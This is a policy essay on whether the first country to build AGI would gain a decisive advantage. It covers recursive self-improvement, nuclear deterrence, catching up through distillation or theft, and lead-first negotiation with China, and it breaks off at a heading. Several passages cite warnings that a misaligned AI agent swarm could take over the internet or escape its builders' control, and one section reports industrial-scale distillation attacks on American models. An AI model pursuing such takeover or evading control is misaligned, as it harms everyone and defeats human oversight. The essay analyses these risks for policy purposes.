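Nobody has built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, so the claim that the first country to do so would dominate the rest is a prediction. People who make it often conflate separate claims, as Mateusz points out. It may be possible in principle to build an AI that would give a superpower a decisive advantage, yet impossible for the United States to build one soon enough to justify the investment. In that case, the potential advantage would not be a reason to hurry.

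The argument that AGI would bring one has five premises:

1. AGI arrives as a threshold that governments can recognize.
2. AI that improves AI turns a small lead into a large one.
3. The leader turns that lead into economic and military power quickly enough to use it.
4. The new power defeats a nuclear-armed rival's ability to retaliate.
5. The rival cannot copy, steal or match the technology in time.

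Most military technologies would fail at least one of these tests. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would pass them. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he contrasts it with stealth and hypersonic missiles, where he considers an American lead highly desirable but not strictly necessary.

### A threshold that governments can recognize

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) expects the dangers of advanced AI to grow as systems reason better, act more independently and contribute more to research, rather than to appear at a single milestone. CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. But it warns that the phases might blur together.

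Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why this matters by numbering the levels of AI capability. Advocates of racing seem to imagine a level at which a country dominates every country below it, including a rival just one level behind. It seems more plausible that domination requires a large gap, so that a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

If progress is that gradual, a pause sets a country back roughly in proportion to its length. If there is a threshold, the country could lose everything by pausing for the same time, because its rival might cross the threshold during the pause. Belief in a threshold therefore makes even short delays seem dangerous.

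Belief in a decisive advantage also affects how officials would react to news of a breakthrough. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI brought a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

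Experts disagree so much about what AGI is that a recognizable threshold is unlikely. But the rest of the argument can hold without one, since a country far enough ahead could dominate its rivals whether or not anyone agreed that it had built AGI.

### AI that improves AI

Suppose a Chinese laboratory is seven months behind an American one. At a steady pace, the American lead stays at seven months' worth of improvements. If AI then quadruples the pace of research, the American laboratory makes twenty-eight months' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, before its rival gets the same speedup. The rival may still be only seven months behind on the calendar, so the leader would have about seven months to use its larger lead before the rival had everything the leader has now.

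AI companies report that AI already does much of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from engineers writing their own code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing entire files. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a self-reported productivity gain of roughly fourfold. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and people can misjudge their own productivity, but the trend is clearly upward.

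In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI is good enough to keep speeding up its own progress without more staff or chips. Better AI makes research more productive, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself only if the gain in productivity outweighs the growing difficulty.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research institute Epoch AI. For progress to accelerate by itself, each point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from the gains engineers report that a point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Their figures imply that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. At 9% a point, that would make research about one and a half times as productive, but it would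 need to become nearly twice as productive for progress to accelerate by itself.

The feedback is therefore real but not yet self-sustaining, though the estimate has been rising. In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Given this uncertainty, the difference between 9% and 15% is small.

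Fully automating research might not cause an intelligence explosion, although Good thought a machine able to design better machines "unquestionably" would. Cunningham and colleagues show that the process can fizzle out if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. Shortages of chips for experiments, good data, or human judgment about which ideas to try could also hold it back. AI might become very good at making AI training more efficient without becoming much better at anything else, which would give a country a lead with little military use.

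Recent tests suggest that AI does some research tasks better than others. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their own models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but usually failed at complex debugging. METR also tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The agents started from a record set in March 2026 and improved on it only slightly, according to The Decoder. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit, which saves people the easy work but leaves them the hard work.

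If chips limit the pace of AI progress, the United States would keep its lead because it has more of them, but its lead would grow slowly. If better algorithms are enough without more chips, progress could be explosive, but a rival with fewer chips might achieve it too. Explosive progress that only one country can achieve would bring a decisive advantage, but that combination is harder to get than either condition alone.

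### Converting AI into power

CNAS identifies five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, more influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control, and downstream political effects. Loss of control would probably weaken the leading country, and the political effects could weaken it too. CNAS advises Washington to cushion AGI's impact on American society to protect social cohesion.

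The other mechanisms work only if the leader can use AGI to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. An AI engineer that costs more to run than the people it replaces adds little to national power, however clever it is. This is why CNAS thinks AGI might not translate into national power. The United States won few concessions from Stalin while it alone had atomic weapons, which suggests that even a working weapon may not bring influence.

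Fearon, the political scientist who studied bargaining over arms, explains where the delays come from in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Even if AGI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight brilliantly, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions about production, and teach an army to use the drones. Those people have different goals and hold information they don't share. Fearon thinks the largest military gains may go to the country that uses AGI to make its defense industry more efficient, which depends at least as much on its government and society as on its AI.

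Advocates of racing expect AGI to shorten all these steps. According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the participants in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But better technology is only part of what a country needs to turn an AI lead into military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has advanced slowly. If a country with a seven-month lead needs two years to equip its army, its rival will have matched the AI that put it ahead long before the army is ready.

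Cyberattacks are the main exception, since software needs no factory, but their record is modest. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine, yet never caused a general collapse of Ukrainian society. AGI might do much better. Fearon grants that a country would be far stronger in a conventional war, at least for a time, if it could remove every hostile intrusion from its own systems while disabling an enemy's military communications, but he doesn't know whether such a capability is realistic.

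### Finding submarines and stopping missiles

A country has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. Submarines are likely to survive because they are hard to find, and China and Russia also have mobile missile launchers that can scatter in a crisis.

An attacker would have to overcome all of these defenses at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists what that would require. To defeat launch on warning, the policy of firing back when sensors detect incoming missiles, the attacker would need either very fast weapons or a way to disable the response. It would also have to track every missile submarine in real time and sink them all within minutes, because a single one can carry hundreds of warheads. Finally, it would have to find and destroy the mobile launchers.

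A submarine's sound may be too weak for any one sensor to identify, but AI might detect it by combining readings from thousands of underwater microphones, drones and satellites, a technique called sensor fusion. Similar software could search satellite images and radio signals for mobile launchers. AI might also direct interceptors at incoming missiles or tell warheads from decoys. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical.

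Fearon thinks a disarming strike is very unlikely to succeed against a country that has prepared well, because thousands of things would have to go right the first time. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 submarines and launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. Even with AGI, the attacker wouldn't know the odds, because nobody can rehearse the strike against the real target. Fearon also cites the researcher Edward Geist, who goes further and argues that combining the necessary sensor data may be beyond any computer.

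The target can also make the problem harder:

| What AI might do | How a rival might respond |
|---|---|
| Track submarines across the oceans | Deploy decoys, or move submarines to large lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai |
| Find mobile launchers | Build decoys and move launchers at random |
| Hack the systems that control nuclear weapons | Cut those systems off from other networks and use secret codes printed on paper |
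| Intercept missiles | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver the bomb by sea or by smuggling |

Some of these responses already exist. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defense could stop, apparently in part because it worries about American defenses. Fearon asks why a country that cannot keep out drugs should expect to keep out a small nuclear device, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. He adds that the effects of a cyberattack on command systems would probably wear off, so the attacker would then need to bomb the country or overthrow its government.

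An attack that disabled most of a rival's nuclear weapons might still be a disaster for the attacker. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers tiny drones that would jam missile launchers with small explosions, and concludes that they would be unlikely to disable everything and could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Leaders differ in how much retaliation they would risk, but few would accept the loss of dozens of cities.

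Fearon concludes that no amount of economic growth or improvement in conventional weapons would let a country conquer a nuclear power. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy but is still quite secure against invasion. He compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The stronger side can lose if it cares less about the outcome.

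Fearon's case depends on the rival having time to respond. He admits that how quickly a country restores its deterrent would depend on its politics and organization. A country that doesn't know its submarines have become visible has no reason to move them. China's arsenal is also much smaller than Russia's, though it is growing fast. The rival would probably notice the danger and adapt if AI progress took years, but it might not if superintelligence arrived secretly within months.

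That uncertainty is a good reason to strengthen deterrence in advance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States invest in resilience and in countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. If Fearon is right, these measures would work, and a country would lose less by coming second.

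### Whether the rival can catch up

The seven-month average gap between Chinese models and the American frontier is one of several estimates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind, but that estimate covers only cyber tasks. Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. That lag is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries, because some open-weight models are American and a Chinese company may keep its best model private. All three comparisons concern today's models, so they don't show how long the gap would last if AI took over AI research.

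One way to catch up is distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" with little loss of performance. Companies routinely distill their own models, but distilling a competitor's is disputed.

China's Commerce Ministry was objecting to a claim made on September 8, 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the companies had sent millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini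 and Grok since at least late 2024 and obtained billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process). They alleged that the companies had misused accounts and hidden their identities behind proxies, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' development strategy. This is an accusation by one side in a rivalry, and China's embassy in Washington had denied earlier claims, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. If the agencies are right, an American lead is hard to keep as long as American companies sell access to their best models. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the U.S. government's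 plan to stop the practice would worry Chinese laboratories much.

If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distillation, that would also support ChinaTalk's argument that an American pause would slow them too. A company can use distillation to catch up, but it would need its own research to move ahead.

Stealing a model would close the gap faster, since a thief who copied its weights would have the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a major state. They put AI companies at level two or three and think the companies are unlikely to reach four or five within a few months. They also mention evidence that extra data and chips bring diminishing returns, which would make catching up easier than pushing ahead.

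American strategists seem to agree that the losing country could recover, at least if it is the United States. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. If that plan could work, China could presumably use it too.

None of these methods is certain to work. A company can distill only models it can use, so a laboratory could block distillation by keeping its most capable system for its own research, though it would lose sales. A thief also needs enough chips and engineers to run and improve a stolen model. And AI may help defenders protect their weights before it helps attackers steal them. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats the ease of catching up as one of two main uncertainties, along with whether AI progress leads to superintelligence. If progress does lead to superintelligence, even a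 narrow lead could be decisive. If it doesn't, the article favors putting resources into spreading the technology through the economy over an unlimited effort to build the most advanced models.

### What a temporary advantage requires

A temporary or limited advantage can do without some of the five premises, as the next table shows.

| Premise | Lasting domination | Domination for a year | Useful lead without domination |
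|---|---|---|---|
| A recognizable threshold | No | No | No |
| AI widens a small lead | Yes, unless the lead is already large | Yes, unless the lead is already large | No |
| Fast conversion into power | Yes | Yes | Yes, for at least one use |
| Defeat of nuclear retaliation | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rival cannot catch up | Yes, unless the leader stops it by force | Only for that year | Only while the lead is in use |

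The scenario in the last column is fairly likely. A country might use AI to improve its missile targeting and seize an island before its rival could adapt. Fearon expects a nuclear deterrent to protect a country's vital territory much better than disputed territory at the margins. His example of a case where better targeting could help is a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Over time he expects AI to favor defenders, because attackers must cross open ground where the other side can see them. A brief advantage might be enough to take Taiwan but not to rule China or the United States.

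The first column includes an exception for force because a leader that destroyed its rivals' laboratories and factories before they caught up would not need a lasting technical lead. The same is true of the state that could disable its rivals' weapons for a year.

Mateusz describes less extreme results, such as a lead that would let the United States bargain from a stronger position or win a war against China, though with heavy losses. He also warns that an AI could be powerful enough to destabilize the world without giving any government reliable control over others, so a race could end without a winner.

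### Why a small chance may be enough

A cautious government might race even if it doubted the argument. If its leaders thought each of the five premises had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%.

In the earlier RAND example, second place was worth 60, and racing became the dominant strategy if that value fell below 50. If permanent domination were worth 0, a 3% chance of it would reduce the expected value of second place only to 58, and mutual restraint would remain stable. But leaders may regard the permanent loss of independence as far worse than an ordinary defeat. If they valued it at −1,000, the expected value of second place would fall to about 27. The first-mover term would rise to about 15, above the shared risk of 10, and racing would dominate. At that valuation, racing would dominate whenever the chance of permanent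 domination exceeded about 1%.

This is why criticizing individual premises may not change a strategist's mind. Fearon could convince a government that a disarming strike was very unlikely without convincing it that the chance was below 1%. No experiment could settle the question before somebody had built AGI.

The conclusion depends, however, on applying this caution to only one kind of disaster. If racing by either country added a 1% chance of an equally bad accident, the shared risk would rise from 10 to 20, and mutual restraint would be stable again. The choice would then depend on whether 3% and 1% were good estimates, and nobody can reliably estimate either.

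Fearon sees a deeper problem with planning around capabilities that nobody can rule out. If AGI might do anything that physics allows, the possible threats are endless and nobody can guard against them all. Racing to acquire such powers would also make little sense, he argues, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

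## Building a lead first and negotiating with China afterwards

Some American writers accept that hurried development is dangerous but don't want the United States to slow down yet. They want it to get far enough ahead of China that it can slow down without losing its lead, and then to negotiate from that stronger position. If this worked, nobody would have to choose between safety and the lead. Whether it can work depends on how much time a lead provides and whether China would accept the terms.

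### The strategy and its authors

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes an early version of this plan, which Amodei called the "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build more powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Its military strength and its offer to share AI's benefits would win over more and more countries, until even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the offer. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. Under this plan, negotiation with China would come last, when China had little left to bargain with.

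Aschenbrenner cares more about how the leader uses its time. He argues that a country two months ahead has no margin for safety, while one two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by spending extra months on controlling its systems. He also wants the United States to use its lead to set safety rules for everyone else. His precedent is nuclear nonproliferation, in which countries that gave up the bomb received help with nuclear power. This is a poor precedent for China, because many of the countries that accepted the bargain were under American protection, and the Soviet Union helped write the treaty only after it had built a large arsenal of its own.

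In *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thought the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling and distillation. In its hopeful scenario, China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match a model that an American company releases in 2028, and Washington gains "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the other scenario, the two countries are nearly tied, so companies rush out products and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic's claim is milder than Aschenbrenner's because the company says the competition has no finish line.

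By September 2026 Amodei no longer wanted to wait for a large lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asks developers to slow down now, in a coordinated way that preserves the United States' lead. He also acknowledges that the size of that lead limits how far democracies can slow down among themselves (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). For China he proposes four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*). In the November sequel, he wants to pursue talks with China while "holding the line on export controls".

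### How much time a lead buys

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. The leader then slows to a fraction r of that speed, and the rival does not slow. After t months the leader has made rt months of progress and the rival has made t, so the lead has shrunk to L − (1 − r)t. It reaches zero after L/(1 − r) months. The table shows how long that takes.

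| Lead at the start | Leader stops | Leader works at half speed | Leader works at 90% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 120 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 240 months |

A leader that uses up its lead L always delays its own AI by L in total, whether it slows down or stops. At half speed, a six-month lead lasts a year, but the leader makes only six months of progress in that year instead of twelve. Its AI is delayed by six months, the same as if it had stopped until its rival caught up.

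Amodei wants "an extra year or two" for work on alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his November essay, reports him as saying that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Using up all of that lead would give six months to a year for the work and leave the two countries level. Taking one year and still finishing six months ahead would require a lead of 18 months. Taking two years would require 30 months, which is more than Anthropic hopes to have by 2028. If China does not slow down, the United States cannot get Amodei's year or two without giving up more of its lead than he would accept.

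The measures he has actually proposed would give up much less of the American lead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the group's model to estimate their effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). A waiting period of 60 to 90 days before new models could work on their successors would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay. His estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the United States could adopt these measures and keep most of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that concrete safety demands would set the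 United States back by perhaps 1 to 2% in the race. Such small delays also add little time for safety work. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead, so he considers a deal with China likely to be necessary.

The formula is too pessimistic if China also slows. If its speed falls to a fraction s, the lead lasts L/(s − r) months. With an American lead of six months, an American speed of one half and a Chinese speed of three quarters, the lead lasts two years and American AI is delayed by twelve months, both twice as long as if China kept its full speed. ChinaTalk gives a reason to expect China to slow, which is that Chinese companies progress faster by following American ones. It calls this drafting. Chinese companies distil American models, copy methods that Americans have already proved, and buy training data months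 later at a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting China would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American laboratories held each new model back for six months, Chinese laboratories would go about six months without new models to learn from.

The formula is also too pessimistic if American research is faster to begin with. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research group Forethought, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, and that the lead in models matters less. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one and would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore work at 53% of full speed and still match the Chinese laboratory's pace. Even if Chinese models became as good as American ones,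 the United States could run about nine times as many copies of its own, so the two countries would not be equally powerful.

A laboratory 1.9 times as fast as its rival should gain almost eleven months on it every year, yet the measured gap has averaged about seven months in total. Drafting may explain the difference, but if so, it is hard to rely on both corrections at once. As long as China drafts behind the United States, it slows when America slows, but the American lead stays short. If Washington cuts China off, the lead should grow, but an American slowdown will no longer hold China back, and the United States would have to rely on its compute.

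### Keeping the lead

Anthropic's case that the lead can grow is based on chips. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and a study that estimates American companies would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if controls were tighter.

The controls have not fully cut off China's access to restricted chips, however. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

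ChinaTalk's figure of a 13- or 14-month lead without Chinese copying is near the bottom of Anthropic's target range, so the United States would have to stop almost all of that copying just to reach the target. Getting much further would take faster American progress or tighter limits on China's chip supply. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning and blocking suspicious requests may have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, but it expects them to adapt. Chinese companies can also learn from the code a model writes and the steps it takes, which customers can still see.

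Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or research secrets. If a company rushed to get two years ahead and its weights were then stolen, both countries would have the model. Parrack argues that slower development would give American laboratories time to secure their weights and secrets. This favors slowing down before the lead is large.

The lead also takes time to build. If China progressed at half the American pace, the American lead would grow by half a month every month, and going from six months to 18 would take two years. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, the danger would arrive before the United States had built the lead that was meant to give it time to respond. That is a good reason to start slowing down now, as he proposes,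 but the United States would have to do so with the lead it already has.

### Spending it on safety

An American company can't use the country's lead over China to pause by itself. American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that stopped for a year would fall behind its American competitors long before China caught up. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security and run tests on a model called Astra. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

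Amodei proposes an agreement among companies in democratic countries, with an antitrust exemption so that they can legally limit the rate of progress. A law would work better because it would also bind companies that didn't want to sign, but President Trump opposes slowing down.

A large lead should make caution easier because, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with no close rival can take precautions and still win. But the leader in that model wants only to win, while a government that believes in decisive advantage may want to win soon. Waiting will become harder for that government as it gets closer to a system that would end the contest, especially if it suspects that spies could erase its lead at any time.

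Aschenbrenner would give up part of the lead "if necessary" but gives no test for when it is necessary. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks it can be built safely nor how he would find out that he was wrong. Without a test agreed in advance, whoever is in charge must decide whether to give up the lead when it is most valuable.

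### Whether China would bargain or speed up

Anthropic believes that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, and that a lead would let democracies obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. The reasoning is that a country with little hope of winning gives up little by agreeing not to race. In the RAND model, with second place worth 60, a Chinese government with an even chance of coming first expects 70 from a race, so a deal must be worth more than 70 to attract it. If its chance falls to 10%, it expects only 54, and any deal worth more than that would attract it.

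However, the American slowdown after the deal would raise China's chances again. A column in The New Indian Express describes a two-country race model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to take advantage. In the model, Subversion ends when the weaker country comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. The columnist therefore faults Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing accident data with Beijing. The criticism is persuasive, although chip controls would at least slow the sprint.

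The Cold War record is mixed, but it favors the skeptics. Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan when only America had the bomb. In January 1964, when the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles, President Johnson proposed that both countries freeze their numbers under inspection. The Soviet Union refused and went on building. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which Amodei uses as his model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself, began only in November 1969, after the Soviets had roughly caught up in land-based missiles.

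One part of the story supports building a lead. The Soviet premier rejected limits on missile defenses in 1967, but his government accepted them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, after the United States had begun to build its own system. Soviet leaders probably feared that the American technology would prove better. An expected American lead seems to have given them more reason to negotiate than an existing one did, perhaps because a treaty could still prevent the expected lead.

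Lifland would reverse the order of the lead-first plan. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says that stopping and then resuming in a worse position looks like a "blunder". By the arithmetic above, a failed three-month pause would shorten the US lead by at most three months. That is half of a six-month lead, so the objection is serious. But the loss is known in advance, and the United States would learn whether China will make a deal years earlier than under the lead-first plan.

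### Promises by the stronger side

Even if China wanted a deal, it would have to believe the United States would keep its side after winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that two states can fail to reach a bargain that both prefer because neither can trust the other to honor it once their relative power has changed. Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that large, rapid shifts in power make bargaining break down.

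Suppose the benefits of AI are worth 100, and China could secure 40 of them by competing hard now, at a cost of 15. The United States asks China not to compete and promises it 40 later. But once the United States is far ahead, China could force it to hand over only 10, so a future president could offer 10 and China would have to accept. If Chinese leaders expect that, they will compete, because holding back is worth 10 to them and competing is worth 40 − 15 = 25. Both countries would be better off if China could rely on the promise.

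China will trust the promise only if it would lose less from its weaker bargaining position than from competing. Here it would lose 30 from the weaker position and 15 from competing, so it would not trust the promise. If the American lead were useful but not decisive and reduced China's share from 40 to 30, China would lose only 10 and would hold back. Promises to share later are therefore most believable when the lead is not decisive, but the lead-first strategy appeals most to people who think it would be. Those people also have the least reason to expect China to wait, and China could instead attack the American program before it succeeds.

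The weaker side has historical reasons to doubt the stronger side's promises. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until international controls were in place, while the Soviet Gromyko Plan would have required it to destroy them first. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, Britain and the United States, but Russia invaded twenty years later. The United States has also left agreements, including the ABM Treaty in 2002.

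The usual answer is that democracies make more credible promises, because courts, legislatures and allies can make a government keep them. After 1945 the United States joined institutions that limited its own freedom, and Western Europe and Japan came to trust it. But those countries also needed its protection from the Soviet Union, whereas China would be making a deal with the country it fears. A new US administration can also reverse its predecessor's policy without breaking any law.

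The other solution is for the United States to make concessions in advance. In the example, an immediate American concession worth a little more than 15 would make holding back worth more than 25, even if Chinese leaders expected only 10 afterwards. Advanced chips would be the obvious concession, since China wants them badly, but they are what Amodei and Anthropic most want to withhold. Lower tariffs, access to markets or new medicines, and the right to inspect American data centers would strengthen China's AI programs less. None of these concessions would stop a dominant United States from changing its mind later, though inspectors could at least warn Beijing beforehand.

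### Tegmark and the "entente delusion"

*The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 reply to *Machines of Loving Grace* by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who runs the Future of Life Institute, calls Amodei's strategy a delusion because it assumes that the coalition could control the AGI it built. Tegmark thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, the first country to build AGI would lose control of it, and no one would win the race. Scaling up quickly to gain a lead would make this worse, because it leaves less time to learn how to control AGI.

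Tegmark proposes that each country develop "tool AI", meaning useful systems that people can show to be controllable. Each government would set safety standards for its own companies, as it does for aircraft and medicines, and nobody would be allowed to build AGI that didn't meet them. He thinks China would do this even without trusting America, because the Communist Party doesn't want to lose control to a machine either.

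Aschenbrenner would answer that the lead gives the leader time to learn how to control AGI. That works if learning control takes a year or two and the lead is that long, but not if it takes ten years. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, and Amodei thinks it might make a great difference, but neither can show that he is right. Supporters of the entente can also argue that somebody less careful will build AGI if the democracies don't. That is a strong argument against the democracies holding back alone, but Tegmark expects China to hold back too. Supporters who make this argument are assuming, without showing it, that China's leaders would not.

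Critics of Tegmark's plan reply that a rival far behind has more reason to make a deal, which fits his plan better than they may intend. China would be more willing to adopt safety standards if it had no prospect of winning by ignoring them. But the United States would need to gain that lead before anybody built an AI that people could not control, and without hurrying towards such an AI itself. Chip controls might achieve this, since they slow China without speeding up American research.

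Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but sees a related contradiction in the strategy. It treats AI as powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and all other sources of national strength. If AI is that powerful, he asks, why assume the United States will still control it? An AI too weak to escape control might also be too weak to bring China to terms. The strategy needs an AI that is strong enough to bring China to terms but still obedient, and Amodei's own warnings about misaligned agents make that harder to count on.

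Amodei has moved some way towards Tegmark since 2024, when he wanted the coalition to scale quickly, but he still opposes a pause. Thezvi repeats the writer Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, then China is his main objection, and a treaty could remove it. If he would not, he opposes a pause even without a rival, because of the benefits he expects from AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

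## The objection that China would not honor a pause

A treaty could remove the fear of China as a reason to race, but only if China signed it and kept to it. Many American officials doubt that it would. According to The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*, Vice President JD Vance called AI development an "arms race" with China in May 2025. He said that if America paused over safety concerns, it might find itself "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

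President Trump made a similar case in an interview broadcast on November 8, 2026. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he said of AI, adding that this would put the United States at "an unbelievable disadvantage" (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Financial Express' *China has no guardrails* reports that he didn't "mind guardrails" but opposed any regulation that would leave the country in "a deep second position". In September he had also said that winning would help to deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

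Trump added that China "has no guardrails". Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a government security review before offering a chatbot to the public. The reviewers care much more about political content than about how powerful a model is, but US law doesn't limit how powerful a model can be either.

The objection combines four claims: China might refuse to join a pause, join and cheat, join in good faith but fail to restrain its own companies, or obey every rule and use the time to catch up. These claims need different evidence, and the last makes the first less likely, because a country that could catch up within the rules of a pause would have a good reason to join one.

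### Whether China would join

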